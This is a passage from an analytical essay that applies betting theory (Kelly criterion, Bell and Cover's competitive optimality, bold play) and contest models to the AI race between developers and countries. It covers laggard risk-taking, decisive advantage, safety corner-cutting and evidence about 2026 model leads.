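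This result is a problem for Drexler's hopes, because governments usually make decisions about next year's budget, not about a thousandfold increase in wealth. He knew this, and much of his 2018 talk was about persuading serious people to discuss very large gains before they arrived, so that draft agreements would be ready when events made the old policies look absurd.

### Whether the sure half is on offer

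The calculation also assumes that a party which agrees to share will get its 500 and keep it. A rival could sign an agreement and then race in secret, or honour it until it became strong enough to take everything.

A cautious party can accept a substantial risk that an agreement will be broken. Suppose that a broken agreement leaves it with 0.5, the same as losing the race, and that racing now would give it an even chance of winning. With log utility, it should accept the agreement unless the chance of betrayal exceeds about 45%. With square-root utility, the limit is 29%. A party with linear utility shouldn't accept any risk of betrayal, because even without that risk it sees almost no difference between sharing and racing.

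Drexler hoped that better defensive technology would reduce the danger by letting each side protect itself without threatening the other. In his 2024 article, he says that one party's resources need not endanger another's security, but he leaves the details for further work. He also concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem however rich everyone becomes. These gaps are large because a state that holds half of the world's wealth can't be sure of keeping it if it can't defend it.

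The same utility functions lead to very different choices if a rival refuses to share at all. Suppose that staying out of the race means the rival wins for certain and leaves the other party with 0.5, while entering gives that party some chance of 1,000 and otherwise the same 0.5. As long as racing doesn't reduce either payoff, entering has the higher expected utility under every utility function in the table, even with a 1% chance of winning. A party that would need a 91% chance of winning to give up a guaranteed half share has no such reason to stay out when nobody is offering it that share.

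## When the aim is to beat a rival

In Drexler's example, each party cares about how much it ends up with. A racer might care instead about ending up with more than its rival, in which case it can lose even if both end up rich. Robert Bell and Thomas Cover proved that the Kelly criterion is relevant to such contests even if there is only one round. Their theorem is the best argument for Kelly that doesn't depend on repeated bets, and it is still in use. *Investing is Compression* (Stiffelman, 2026), for example, defends the criterion partly because it is "competitively optimal in a game-theoretic sense".

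### One round against another investor

In *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, Bell and Cover (1988) consider two investors who start with the same amount of money and divide it among the same investments. The market moves once, and they score the result by the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's. The score can be the average ratio, the chance that the first investor finishes ahead, the first investor's expected share of their combined wealth, or any other measure that never falls as the ratio rises. The first investor tries to maximize the score, and the second tries to minimize it.

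The Kelly allocation, also known as the log-optimal portfolio, is the best way to divide the money for every such score. An investor can choose it without knowing how the contest will be scored or how many rounds it will last.

The proof depends on one inequality. If S* is the final wealth of an investor who follows Kelly and S is the final wealth from any other way of dividing the same money, then

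E(S/S*) ≤ 1

where E means the average over everything the market might do. On the 60% coin, a Kelly gambler with $100 ends with $120 or $80. A rival who stakes everything ends with $200 or nothing, so the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly gambler's is 1.67 on heads and 0 on tails, which averages exactly 1. For a rival who stakes half, the ratios are 1.25 and 0.625, and they also average 1.

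The inequality holds in general because the Kelly allocation maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. If some other allocation had an average ratio above 1, moving a little money into it would raise the expected logarithm above its maximum, which is impossible.

### Gambling before the market opens

The inequality limits the average ratio, but a rival can still finish ahead most of the time. Suppose both gamblers start with $100, and the Kelly gambler stakes 20% on a single flip while the rival stakes 21%. The rival ends with $121 against $120 on heads, and $79 against $80 on tails. The rival therefore finishes ahead whenever the coin lands heads, which happens 60% of the time.

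The Kelly gambler could respond by staking 22%, the rival could go to 23%, and so on until both stake everything. Neither would then want to stake less, because whoever did would finish ahead only if the coin landed tails, which happens 40% of the time. So if the only aim is to finish ahead and the coin is the only bet available, the right stake is 100%.

Bell and Cover avoid this result by letting each investor exchange their money for a fair gamble before the market opens. A fair gamble here is any random sum that is never negative and averages no more than the original amount. For example, someone with $100 could toss a fair coin for $200 or nothing, or could keep the $100. Garivaltis (2019) calls this step an "artifice" in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios in Continuous Time*.

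In *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (1980, reprinted in 2011), Bell and Cover solved the case where only finishing ahead counts. In their solution, each investor multiplies their starting money by a random number between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely, then invests the result according to Kelly. An investor with $100 therefore enters the market with between $0 and $200.

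The random multiplier makes a one-dollar advantage almost worthless. Let V be the rival's final wealth as a multiple of what $100 would have become under Kelly betting. The rival wins if the multiplier is below V, which has probability V/2 (or 1 if V is more than 2). V averages at most 1 by the inequality, so the rival's chance of winning is at most one half. The rival who stakes 21% now wins exactly 50% of the time instead of 60%.

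This protection exposes the investor to a 25% chance of losing more than half their money before the coin is flipped, whereas the Kelly stake alone can lose at most 20% on one flip. Cover recommends "a randomized version of the log optimal portfolio" in the notes to his *Selected Papers on Portfolio Theory*, which is very different advice from never betting everything.

Some scores need no preliminary gamble, but Bell and Cover show that these scores must change smoothly where the two investors are level. The average ratio and the share of combined wealth meet this requirement. The chance of finishing ahead jumps at that point, because a tiny difference in wealth turns a loser into a winner. A decisive race has the same kind of jump if a slightly better system is enough to win lasting dominance.

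Even for the average ratio, the plain Kelly stake is best only against a rival who is expected to use it too. Garivaltis calculates that an investor who maximizes the average ratio should borrow without limit if the rival stakes even slightly less than Kelly. On the 60% coin, where borrowing isn't possible, the best reply to a rival who stakes 10% is to stake everything, which gives an average ratio of 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the Kelly stake.

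### Starting from behind

Bell and Cover also solved the preliminary gamble for investors who start with different amounts. Suppose a leader has $100, a laggard has $50, and only finishing ahead counts. The leader draws a multiplier between 0 and 2 as before, ending with between $0 and $200. The laggard takes a gamble that pays nothing half the time and otherwise pays between $0 and $200, with every amount equally likely. This gamble is fair because its average payout is half of $100, or $50, which is what the laggard started with.

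The laggard goes broke half the time. Otherwise it is level with the leader and wins half of those contests, so its overall chance of winning is one quarter. A laggard with a tenth of the leader's money goes broke 90% of the time and wins 5% of the time. A laggard that still has money should then invest it in the market in Kelly proportions. The optimal strategy under the theorem therefore combines a log-optimal allocation with a chance of ruin that no one with log utility would accept.

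The reason for risking ruin is to be unpredictable. If the leader gambles in this way, a laggard that keeps its $50 also wins a quarter of the time, since the leader's draw falls below $50 that often. But if the leader knows the laggard will keep $50, it can keep its own $100 and win every time.

The leader has to gamble for the same reason. If it keeps its $100, the laggard can gamble for slightly more than $100 and win almost half the time. If the leader instead multiplies its money by a random factor, the laggard's chance falls to a quarter, but the leader may lose most of its money.

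This argument doesn't require a long run of bets, so it avoids much of Samuelson's criticism of Kelly. But it assumes that a racer wants to finish ahead rather than to grow fast, and a racer might not want either.

### A larger share instead of first place

Laggards have less reason to risk ruin if being a close second is better than being a distant second. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, consider an investor who wants the highest expected share of two investors' combined wealth. This investor gains by moving from 20% to 30% of the total, even though they are still in second place. They would also turn down a fair gamble, because winning a dollar adds less to their share than losing a dollar takes away.

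If the rival follows Kelly, the investor should do so too, whichever of them is richer. If the rival departs slightly from Kelly, a leader should depart in the same direction and a laggard in the opposite one. Applying their condition for the best stake to one flip of the 60% coin gives these results:

| Investor's share of total wealth | Best stake if the rival stakes 10% | If the rival stakes 20% | If the rival stakes 30% |
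|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 16% | 20% | 24% |

A laggard's share is nearly proportional to the ratio of its wealth to the leader's, so the laggard should bet much like someone maximizing the average ratio, which means betting heavily when the leader is cautious. When the leader is reckless, the laggard does better to hold back and let the leader lose. A leader has more to lose from a difference in results, so it keeps its bets closer to the laggard's.

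This contradicts the common belief that whoever is behind should take more risk. If the leading AI developer depends on one enormous, fragile project, a trailing developer might do best by keeping its own costs low and waiting for that project to fail. That strategy works only if the race continues after the failure, and it is useless if the leader's success would end the race.

The pattern is reliable only when the rival's stake is fairly close to the Kelly stake. Lo and colleagues found exceptions for laggards whose rivals were further from it, especially over many rounds. Their model also assumes that each investor keeps the same stake throughout, while a real laggard could change its stake as the gap widened or closed.

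### Bold play

A laggard may also face bets that lose money on average. Under the Kelly criterion, the laggard would stake nothing on such bets and so never catch up. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who faces such bets and needs to reach a fixed sum. Schweinsberg (2004) explains in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* that they proved the gambler should always stake everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. They called this strategy bold play.

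Suppose a gambler has $50, needs $100, and can make even-money bets that win 40% of the time. Betting the whole $50 at once succeeds 40% of the time. Betting $10 at a time until the money reaches $100 or runs out succeeds about 12% of the time, and betting $1 at a time succeeds about once in 640 million attempts. Each bet loses money on average, so a long series of small bets makes failure almost certain.

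If the coin instead wins 60% of the time, smaller bets are more likely to succeed. Staking the whole $50 succeeds 60% of the time, $10 bets succeed 88% of the time, and $1 bets almost never fail. So a developer that is behind should prefer one big contest if its rival has the advantage in each small one, and many small contests if it has the advantage itself. A developer with fewer AI chips but better ideas might be in either position.

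Bold play maximizes only the chance of reaching the target. By that measure, a gambler who needs $100 and ends with $99 does no better than one who ends with nothing. This fits a decisive AI race only if second place is worthless.

The argument for betting as much as possible also assumes that the gambler can stake everything. Schweinsberg shows that this can stop being the best strategy when the casino limits the size of a bet. Suppose the limit is between a quarter and a third of the target, and the gambler has slightly less than half of the target. After losing a maximum first bet, the gambler can no longer reach the target with three wins in a row, but could still do so after losing a slightly smaller one. An AI developer faces this kind of limit if it can't buy more chips this year, however much it is willing to spend.

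The argument for bold play also assumes a fixed target. *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* describes a gambler whose debt to a loan shark grows with every bet. At some odds, the growing debt makes bold play worse than other strategies, even though it seems to give the gambler another reason to hurry. The leader in an AI race is also a moving target, because it keeps improving while the laggard tries to catch up.

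### From the stock market to an AI race

In Bell and Cover's model, two investors can buy the same assets on the same terms, their purchases don't change the returns, and neither can interfere with the other's money. An AI race probably meets none of these conditions.

The inequality compares ways of investing in the same market, but developers in a race have different opportunities because they have different chips, engineers and access to electricity. A developer whose best available project is worse than its rival's could follow the Kelly criterion perfectly and still have much less than an even chance of winning.

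The returns also depend on what the racers do, because a developer's chance of winning probably depends on both its own spending and its rival's. Contest success functions describe this relationship. If so, a developer has no fixed market for which to calculate a log-optimal portfolio, and it has to predict how much its rival will spend before it can work out how much to spend itself.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race of this kind between two AI firms. Each firm's profit rises with its own capabilities and falls with its rival's. When the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If that risk is low enough, both firms race at full speed in equilibrium. If it is high enough, this is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches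 up.

The follower in that equilibrium keeps racing because its progress adds nothing to the risk of disaster until it takes the lead. Before then, the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. A follower's speed is therefore weak evidence that it is taking desperate risks.

Racers may also be able to harm each other directly. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through threats to sabotage or destroy data centres. A large lead could endanger the leader by provoking an attack, whereas more money always helps an investor in Bell and Cover's game.

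Scores based on a ratio also do not reflect losses that both sides suffer in equal proportion. A war that destroyed 90% of each side's resources would leave the ratio unchanged. If a disaster destroyed everything, the ratio would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The theorem was meant for investors, who seldom have to consider such a disaster, but the possibility of one is among the main reasons to worry about an AI race.

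### Only winning, or also surviving

For a racer that values only winning, ruin is no worse than any other defeat, so the racer has no reason to keep a reserve that doesn't help it win. If spending more always raises its chance of winning, it should spend everything it has, and Bell and Cover's theorem doesn't imply otherwise. It should still avoid waste and, if the race has later stages, keep money for them.

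Most governments and companies also care what happens to them if they lose. Suppose a leader has twice a laggard's resources and that amount stays fixed. The laggard can accept defeat or take a fair double-or-nothing gamble that would put it narrowly ahead. If it gambles, it has about a 50% chance of winning and otherwise loses everything. If winning is worth 1 and ruin is worth 0, the gamble makes sense only if losing with its resources intact is worth less than 0.5. A laggard with a tenth of the leader's resources has about a 10% chance of overtaking the leader through a fair gamble, so it should gamble only if losing with its resources intact is worth less than 0.1.

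Being far behind is therefore a reason to give up, unless losing is almost as bad as ruin, as it might be in a decisive race. A leader that wants to discourage desperate gambles could promise to let a defeated rival keep whatever it has left, but it shouldn't promise to rescue a rival that has bankrupted itself.

The decision is different if the gamble endangers everyone. Suppose a laggard is certain to lose unless it cuts corners on safety, which would give it a 10% chance of winning and a 5% chance of causing a disaster for both sides. Cutting corners is worthwhile for the laggard only if losing is more than a third (5/15) as bad as the disaster, with both measured against winning. If its chance of winning were only 2%, losing would have to be more than 71% (5/7) as bad.

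Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a similar conclusion from a fuller model of two states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits unless it catches up. A highly hostile laggard that is close enough to have a real chance of winning is willing to cut corners on safety. If such a laggard catches up, the danger to both states falls.

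Limited experimental evidence suggests that people take more risk when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game where each could move one step a round safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also had a higher immediate payoff, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. That risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

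The data didn't support the preregistered hypotheses. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often. That effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the game couldn't test whether people who are losing would endanger everybody.

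The opponent's previous move was a much better predictor. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move after seeing their opponent do so, whether or not the analysis accounted for how they had started. If developers behave the same way, one laggard's gamble could lead a rival to take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

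## Whether the AI race is one bet or many

A developer that falls behind has less reason to gamble if it will get another chance. People who call the AI race a single bet can mean that it will happen only once, that it will decide who is in charge, that nobody can undo the result, or that the winner takes everything. A contest can have any of these properties without the others.

### Four properties of a contest

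| Property | Meaning | An example with only that property |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated | The same choice won't come up again | A town's thousandth-anniversary festival |
| Decisive | The result settles who has power over the others | A parliamentary election |
| Irreversible | Nobody can undo the result | A power station burning its daily coal |
| All-or-nothing | One side gets the whole prize and the rest get nothing | A weekly raffle |

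The festival may make or lose any amount, and next year's taxes can cover a loss. An election decides who governs, but the losers keep some seats and can repeal the winners' laws if they win the next election. Burning coal is irreversible, but the station can burn more or less each day, and no single load is decisive. Someone who loses the raffle can buy another ticket next week.

The betting arguments depend on different properties of the race. Kelly's growth argument requires a repeated bet, and Taleb's warning about ruin requires irreversible losses. Bold play makes most sense when the prize is all-or-nothing. Whether a loser's unspent money keeps its value depends on whether the contest is decisive.

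A decisive AI race is irreversible by definition, since the winner's dominance lasts. But the race could still take many rounds, and the losers might keep something.

Being first with a new technology isn't always decisive. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* notes that the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. John von Neumann and, at times, Bertrand Russell favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The US government instead proposed international control of nuclear weapons in 1946, but the plan collapsed and the Soviet Union built its own bomb in 1949.

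In the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, a book-club post by KatjaGrace (2014), readers disagreed about whether a US attack on the Soviet Union would have worked. One thought the US could have dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* also points out that destroying a rival takes less power than ruling it.

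### How one race could settle everything

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. According to Dialogue Review's summary of his argument, states often don't use such a lead because they fear losing what they have, much as people hesitate to bet all their capital on an even chance of doubling it. An AI system might not have this fear, so whether a lead is decisive depends partly on its holder's attitude to risk.

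The answer also depends on how quickly AI research becomes valuable. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the same comments that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity. The change wouldn't matter much if it were slow or if others saw it coming. Christiano thought an abrupt change was fairly unlikely, and he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without one.

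AI that does AI research could produce that kind of speed, because each model would help build a better one. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

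*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. So the feedback has probably begun, but its strength is uncertain.

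A lead could also become decisive without an attack. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the leading country in AI could simply come to produce almost everything. Under ordinary exponential growth it couldn't, because two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots could do all human work, a country could turn output into more labour and labour into more output, so larger economies would grow faster. In Forethought's simplest model, output after t years is

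Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output today and k sets the pace. Suppose that one country produces 60 units and another 40, and that k is 0.001, so they start out growing at 6% and 4% a year. The larger country's share of the total rises from 60% to 69% after ten years, 86% after 15 and 98% after 16 and a half. (The formula reaches infinity soon afterwards, so it can't hold for long.)

This version leaves out trade. Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so a country with 25% of world output, roughly the American share, couldn't outgrow the other 75%. It would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the US might reach that share through its lead in AI, and notes that the US and its allies together already have it.

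To outgrow the rest of the world, the leading country would have to stop others from copying its technology, which would mean blocking sales that its own companies want to make. Forethought tentatively concludes that the country could outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort. It also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

A company would find it harder to overtake the rest of the world. If it started with $1 trillion of factories and machines, it would have to double them every month for nine months to exceed the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Forethought originally expected a doubling to take about a year once AI could do all human work. It later added that much faster doubling was more plausible if AI software had improved explosively first.

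Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world might not stay ahead, because its rivals could catch up once it reached the limits of technology. Forethought suggests that the country could make its lead permanent by seizing resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. Until then, this route to dominance consists of years of separate investments, so a race of this kind could be decisive and still be many bets.

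### A lead that keeps changing hands

So far the race has looked like a series of rounds. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into one score for each model, and the lead on that score changed hands four times between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November with 153.5, GPT-5.2 retook the lead for OpenAI in December with 153.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro took it in February with 156.6, and GPT-5.4 Pro took it in March with 157.7.

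Some of those changes may be noise, because the margins were mostly about a point or less and each score's uncertainty range is about ten points wide. That would still mean nobody had much of a lead.

Anthropic has since moved ahead on another index, from the company Artificial Analysis. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports a score of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against 62 for the best models from OpenAI and Google.

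Chinese developers have usually been less than a year behind American ones. Epoch AI estimates that their best models have trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

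Evidence from the second half of the year is mixed. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, outranked leading American models at one kind of coding in July. But it was well behind the best models at cyberattacks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

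In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months. In early December, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, in twelfth place with a score of 47.

Much of that last drop came from a change of tests. Artificial Analysis added harder software and research tasks in late October, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version. Qi, who runs an AI company, thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure long, difficult work. That may be right, but with different tests, we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap is new.

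A country can also stay in the race when one of its companies drops out. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Each company is one bet among many for the Chinese government, while a founder may have everything invested in one company.

### How followers catch up

Followers can copy the leaders' ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that several labs built reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But copying takes time. Even a follower that knew at once what to do might need three months for a new training run.

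Followers can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had linked three Chinese companies to about 24,000 accounts that had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. The companies haven't confirmed all the details.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower match a leader's broad abilities with several times less computing power. It doubts this can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, which many followers have. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

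Distillation also ties the follower's progress to the leader's, since a follower can learn more from a better model. But it works only while leaders sell access to their best models. A lab that thought the race was nearly over would have a strong reason to keep its best model to itself, so followers could lose this way to catch up when they most needed it. Qi thinks this has partly begun, because American labs block distillation while using their own models to speed up research.

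A lead in AI also takes time to become a lead in wealth or military power. Forethought expects American companies to sell advanced AI abroad because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the US. German workers might follow an American system's instructions to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would be in Germany. Such sales give a country that loses the race for the best model a good chance of sharing in the gains.

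### What a gap in months can show

The evidence from 2026 shows that being ahead hasn't yet been decisive. It is much weaker evidence about a later stage, because the same lag in months could matter more then.

Suppose a follower is seven months behind the leader, and AI then doubles the leader's pace of research. If the follower's pace also doubles when its models reach the same level, it will still be seven months behind, but that gap will equal what used to be 14 months of progress. A follower without enough computing power to double its pace would fall further behind in months too.

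Whether seven months is a decisive lead depends on what the leader can do in that time. America's four-year nuclear monopoly wasn't decisive. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought that a head start of years, or perhaps only months, would be enough once AI systems did the research. The commenter expected far fewer leaks and no human spies, because no human employees would know the important secrets.

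That claim is speculative, but the benchmark scores can't rule it out, because they mostly cover released models. Followers who depend on those models could be further behind than the scores suggest. The record so far is good evidence that the next round won't be the last, but weak evidence about a round in which AI does most of the research.

### Many rounds, each with a chance of ruin

Suppose the race has many rounds and each carries a 10% chance of ruin. A developer has a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds (0.9^10) and a 12% chance of surviving twenty. To have a 90% chance of surviving twenty, it would have to cut the risk to about 0.5% a round.

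Rounds of betting can come quickly. OpenAI released six numbered versions, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, in under nine months, and twenty releases at that pace would take less than three years. But few of those releases could have ruined the company, so the number of releases is a poor guide to the number of dangerous bets.

The calculation also assumes that the risks in different rounds are independent. If the only danger is a 10% chance that a shared flaw causes ruin in the first round, the chance of surviving all twenty rounds is 90%. Borrowing heavily for every new model creates a new risk each time, whereas a mistaken belief about how to control AI could be a single risk shared by all the rounds.

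Ruin also forfeits every later gain, so even a developer with linear utility has a reason to be careful. Suppose a bold policy has a 10% chance of ruin in each round and earns $1 billion in each round the developer survives. A careful policy has a 2% chance of ruin and earns half as much. The developer pays its earnings out to shareholders, who keep them even if it is later ruined. Over a single round, the bold policy is worth more on average, at $900 million compared with $490 million. Over twenty rounds, the careful policy is worth more, at $8.1 billion compared with $7.9 billion.

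The developer does best by being careful at first and bold in the last eight rounds or so, when it has fewer future earnings to lose. Mossin's bettors stake the same fraction whether they play one round or many, because all their winnings go into the next bet. This developer's earnings don't compound, and its main asset is its place in later rounds. A lab that reinvests its revenue in the next model is more like Kelly's gambler.

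### Small bets before a final one

The early rounds might instead be preparation for one final contest. If winning that contest is all that matters, resources are valuable only for how much they raise the chance of winning, and that chance need not grow logarithmically with resources.

Suppose a rival has 100 units of resources, and a developer with w units wins the final contest with probability

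w/(w + 100)

This is a simple contest success function, in which the developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total. If that chance is treated as utility, the developer's relative risk aversion is twice its share. When the developer is level with its rival, its relative risk aversion is 1, the same as under log utility. It should take more risk than log utility implies when it is behind, and less when it is ahead.

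In a more one-sided contest, having twice the rival's resources might make a developer four times as likely to win as to lose. Its chance of winning is then w²/(w² + 100²). The table gives the best stake on one flip of the 60% coin before the final contest, if the rival doesn't bet.

| Developer's resources | Best stake if chance equals share | Best stake in the more one-sided contest |
|---|---|---|
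| 50 | 30% | 100% |
| 100 | 20% | 21% |
| 200 | 15% | 9% |

A developer level with its rival should stake close to the Kelly amount in both cases, because its chance of winning rises almost linearly with the logarithm of its resources. This supports Kelly betting in the early rounds of a close race, even without a long run of bets. But the argument fails when one side is well ahead. In the more one-sided contest, a laggard with 50 units has a 20% chance of winning if it doesn't bet and 30% if it stakes everything on the coin.

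Accelerating growth can also make early risks more attractive. In Forethought's model, a country that produces 40 units today will produce 100 in 15 years. Suppose it could take a gamble that is equally likely to raise today's output to 50 or lower it to 30. A government with log utility over today's output would refuse, because it would value the gamble the same as a certain 38.7 units. But over 15 years, 50 units would grow to 200, and 30 would grow to about 55. A government with log utility over that later output would accept, because it would value the gamble the same as a certain 104 units.

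### If the next contest is the last

In a final contest, a racer has no later rounds to protect and no growth rate to maximize. To choose a policy, it needs to know only its chances under each one and the utility of each outcome, as in Drexler's choice between racing and sharing.

However, a developer may not know which round of the race is the last. Suppose that staking everything now would raise its chance of winning from 30% to 50% if this round settles the race, but would bankrupt it and cut its chance from 50% to zero if a later round does. A developer that cares only about winning should then stake everything only if it is more than 71% confident that this round is the last. If it would still have a 30% chance in the later round after staking everything now, the threshold falls to 50%.

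The lead changed four times in seven months, which is a good reason to put the chance that any one model generation is final far below either figure. A developer would have reason to raise its estimate if its own research sped up while its rivals' stalled. But its rivals might notice too, and a developer that mistakes an ordinary round for the last one could bankrupt itself while the race was still open.

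## What a partial stake in a race would be

A developer that doesn't know which round is the last may want to stake something between everything and nothing. The standard compromise for gamblers is fractional Kelly, such as staking half of the Kelly amount. It works in a casino because the money they don't bet is safe. The developer has to ask what its reserve would protect, and how much of the benefit it would still get from a smaller stake.

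### Half Kelly and mistaken odds

On the 60% coin, betting half the Kelly stake keeps about 75% of the full stake's growth rate. Betting twice the Kelly stake makes growth negative, at −0.24% a round.

Ziemba and MacLean conclude that nobody should bet more than the Kelly amount, because doing so reduces both growth and safety. They add that wrong estimates make betting the full Kelly amount dangerous. In a larger version of Ziemba's simulation of 700 bets, the worst result from a $1,000 start was $4 with the full Kelly stake and $513 with a quarter of it.

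Suppose a gambler thinks a coin has a 60% chance of winning when the true chance is 55%. The 20% stake, which is the Kelly stake for a 60% coin, then gives almost no growth. Half that stake, 10%, happens to be the Kelly stake for a 55% coin and gives growth of 0.5% a round. A gambler who habitually overestimates the chance of winning should therefore stake less than the formula gives.

Uncertainty about the odds doesn't by itself justify a smaller stake. If the coin is equally likely to be a 55% coin or a 65% one, it has a 60% chance of landing heads on the next flip, and the Kelly stake on that flip is still 20%. The argument for a smaller stake depends on errors tending towards optimism. They often do, because people choose the bets that look best to them, including some whose odds they have overestimated. If two rivals in a race each put their own chance of winning at 60%, at least one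 of them is too optimistic.

### When the stake buys the odds

A developer that invests less in a race probably lowers its chance of winning, whereas a gambler who bets less on a coin doesn't change the odds. In the simplest contest success function, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total investment.

Take a developer with resources of 1 and log utility. It invests s, its rival invests 0.5, and the prize is worth 10. The developer's chance of winning is

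p = s/(s + 0.5)

which is 50% if it invests half of its resources and 67% if it invests everything. A winner gets the prize and keeps whatever it didn't invest, so it ends with 11 − s.

If a loser also keeps what it didn't invest, the developer maximizes

p × ln(11 − s) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s)

The developer does best by investing about 65% of its resources, which gives it a 56% chance of winning. It gives up some chance of winning to keep the remaining 35% if it loses.

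Now suppose a loser has only 0.01 left, however much it held back. The last term becomes the constant ln 0.01, and the best investment rises to 100%. Because a reserve no longer softens a defeat, the developer does better to spend it on reducing the chance of one.

In a third version, investing a share s also adds a 0.5s chance of a shared catastrophe that leaves both sides with 0.01. The best investment falls to about 61%, at which the developer ends up with the prize 38% of the time, compared with 33% if it invests everything. If the added chance of catastrophe is below about 0.24s, the best investment returns to 100%.

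| Result of losing | Best investment with log utility | With linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| The loser keeps what it didn't invest | 65% | 100% |
| The loser has 0.01 left | 100% | 100% |
| The loser has 0.01 left, and investing risks a catastrophe | 61% | 58% |

A developer with log utility has reason to hold back only if doing so protects something. Holding back protects the developer's reserve in the first case and everyone in the third. The developer's risk aversion matters in the first case but hardly at all in the third, where a developer with linear utility invests slightly less than one with log utility.

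The chance of catastrophe also has to depend on what the developer does. If it were 30% whatever the developer invested, the best investment would again be 100%. Tan (2025) derives a general version of this result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, two rivals decide when to deploy advanced AI, and a failure hurts both equally, whoever deployed it. The harm therefore cancels out when each rival compares deploying first with deploying second, so even the prospect of enormous harm doesn't slow the race.

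Tan's result holds if the rival will deploy just as soon and just as dangerously whatever the racer does. It doesn't hold if waiting would make the eventual system safer, or if the rival would wait too.

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance, a potential loss of 100 from a disaster adds 10 to the value of going first, and a potential loss of 1,000 adds 100. In Tan's model, the developers who fear a disaster most may therefore race hardest, as long as they think their own systems are safer than their rivals'.

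A smaller stake can still give most of the chance of winning. In the example above, half the maximum investment gives three-quarters of the maximum chance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a contest function that depends on arrival dates. In its model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. They arrive after 18 months if each puts 50% of its computing power into research.

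A lab that halves its research share arrives after 22.1 months, only about four months later than it otherwise would, because its computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Each month of delay lowers its odds against a rival by about 7%. If it slowed down alone, it would still have about a 27% chance of winning the prize, down from a third. But if the first lab to arrive always won everything, it would lose the whole prize by arriving four months later.

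### Spending within revenue

The most familiar partial stake is a budget. A developer can limit its spending on chips and data centres to what its revenue will support.

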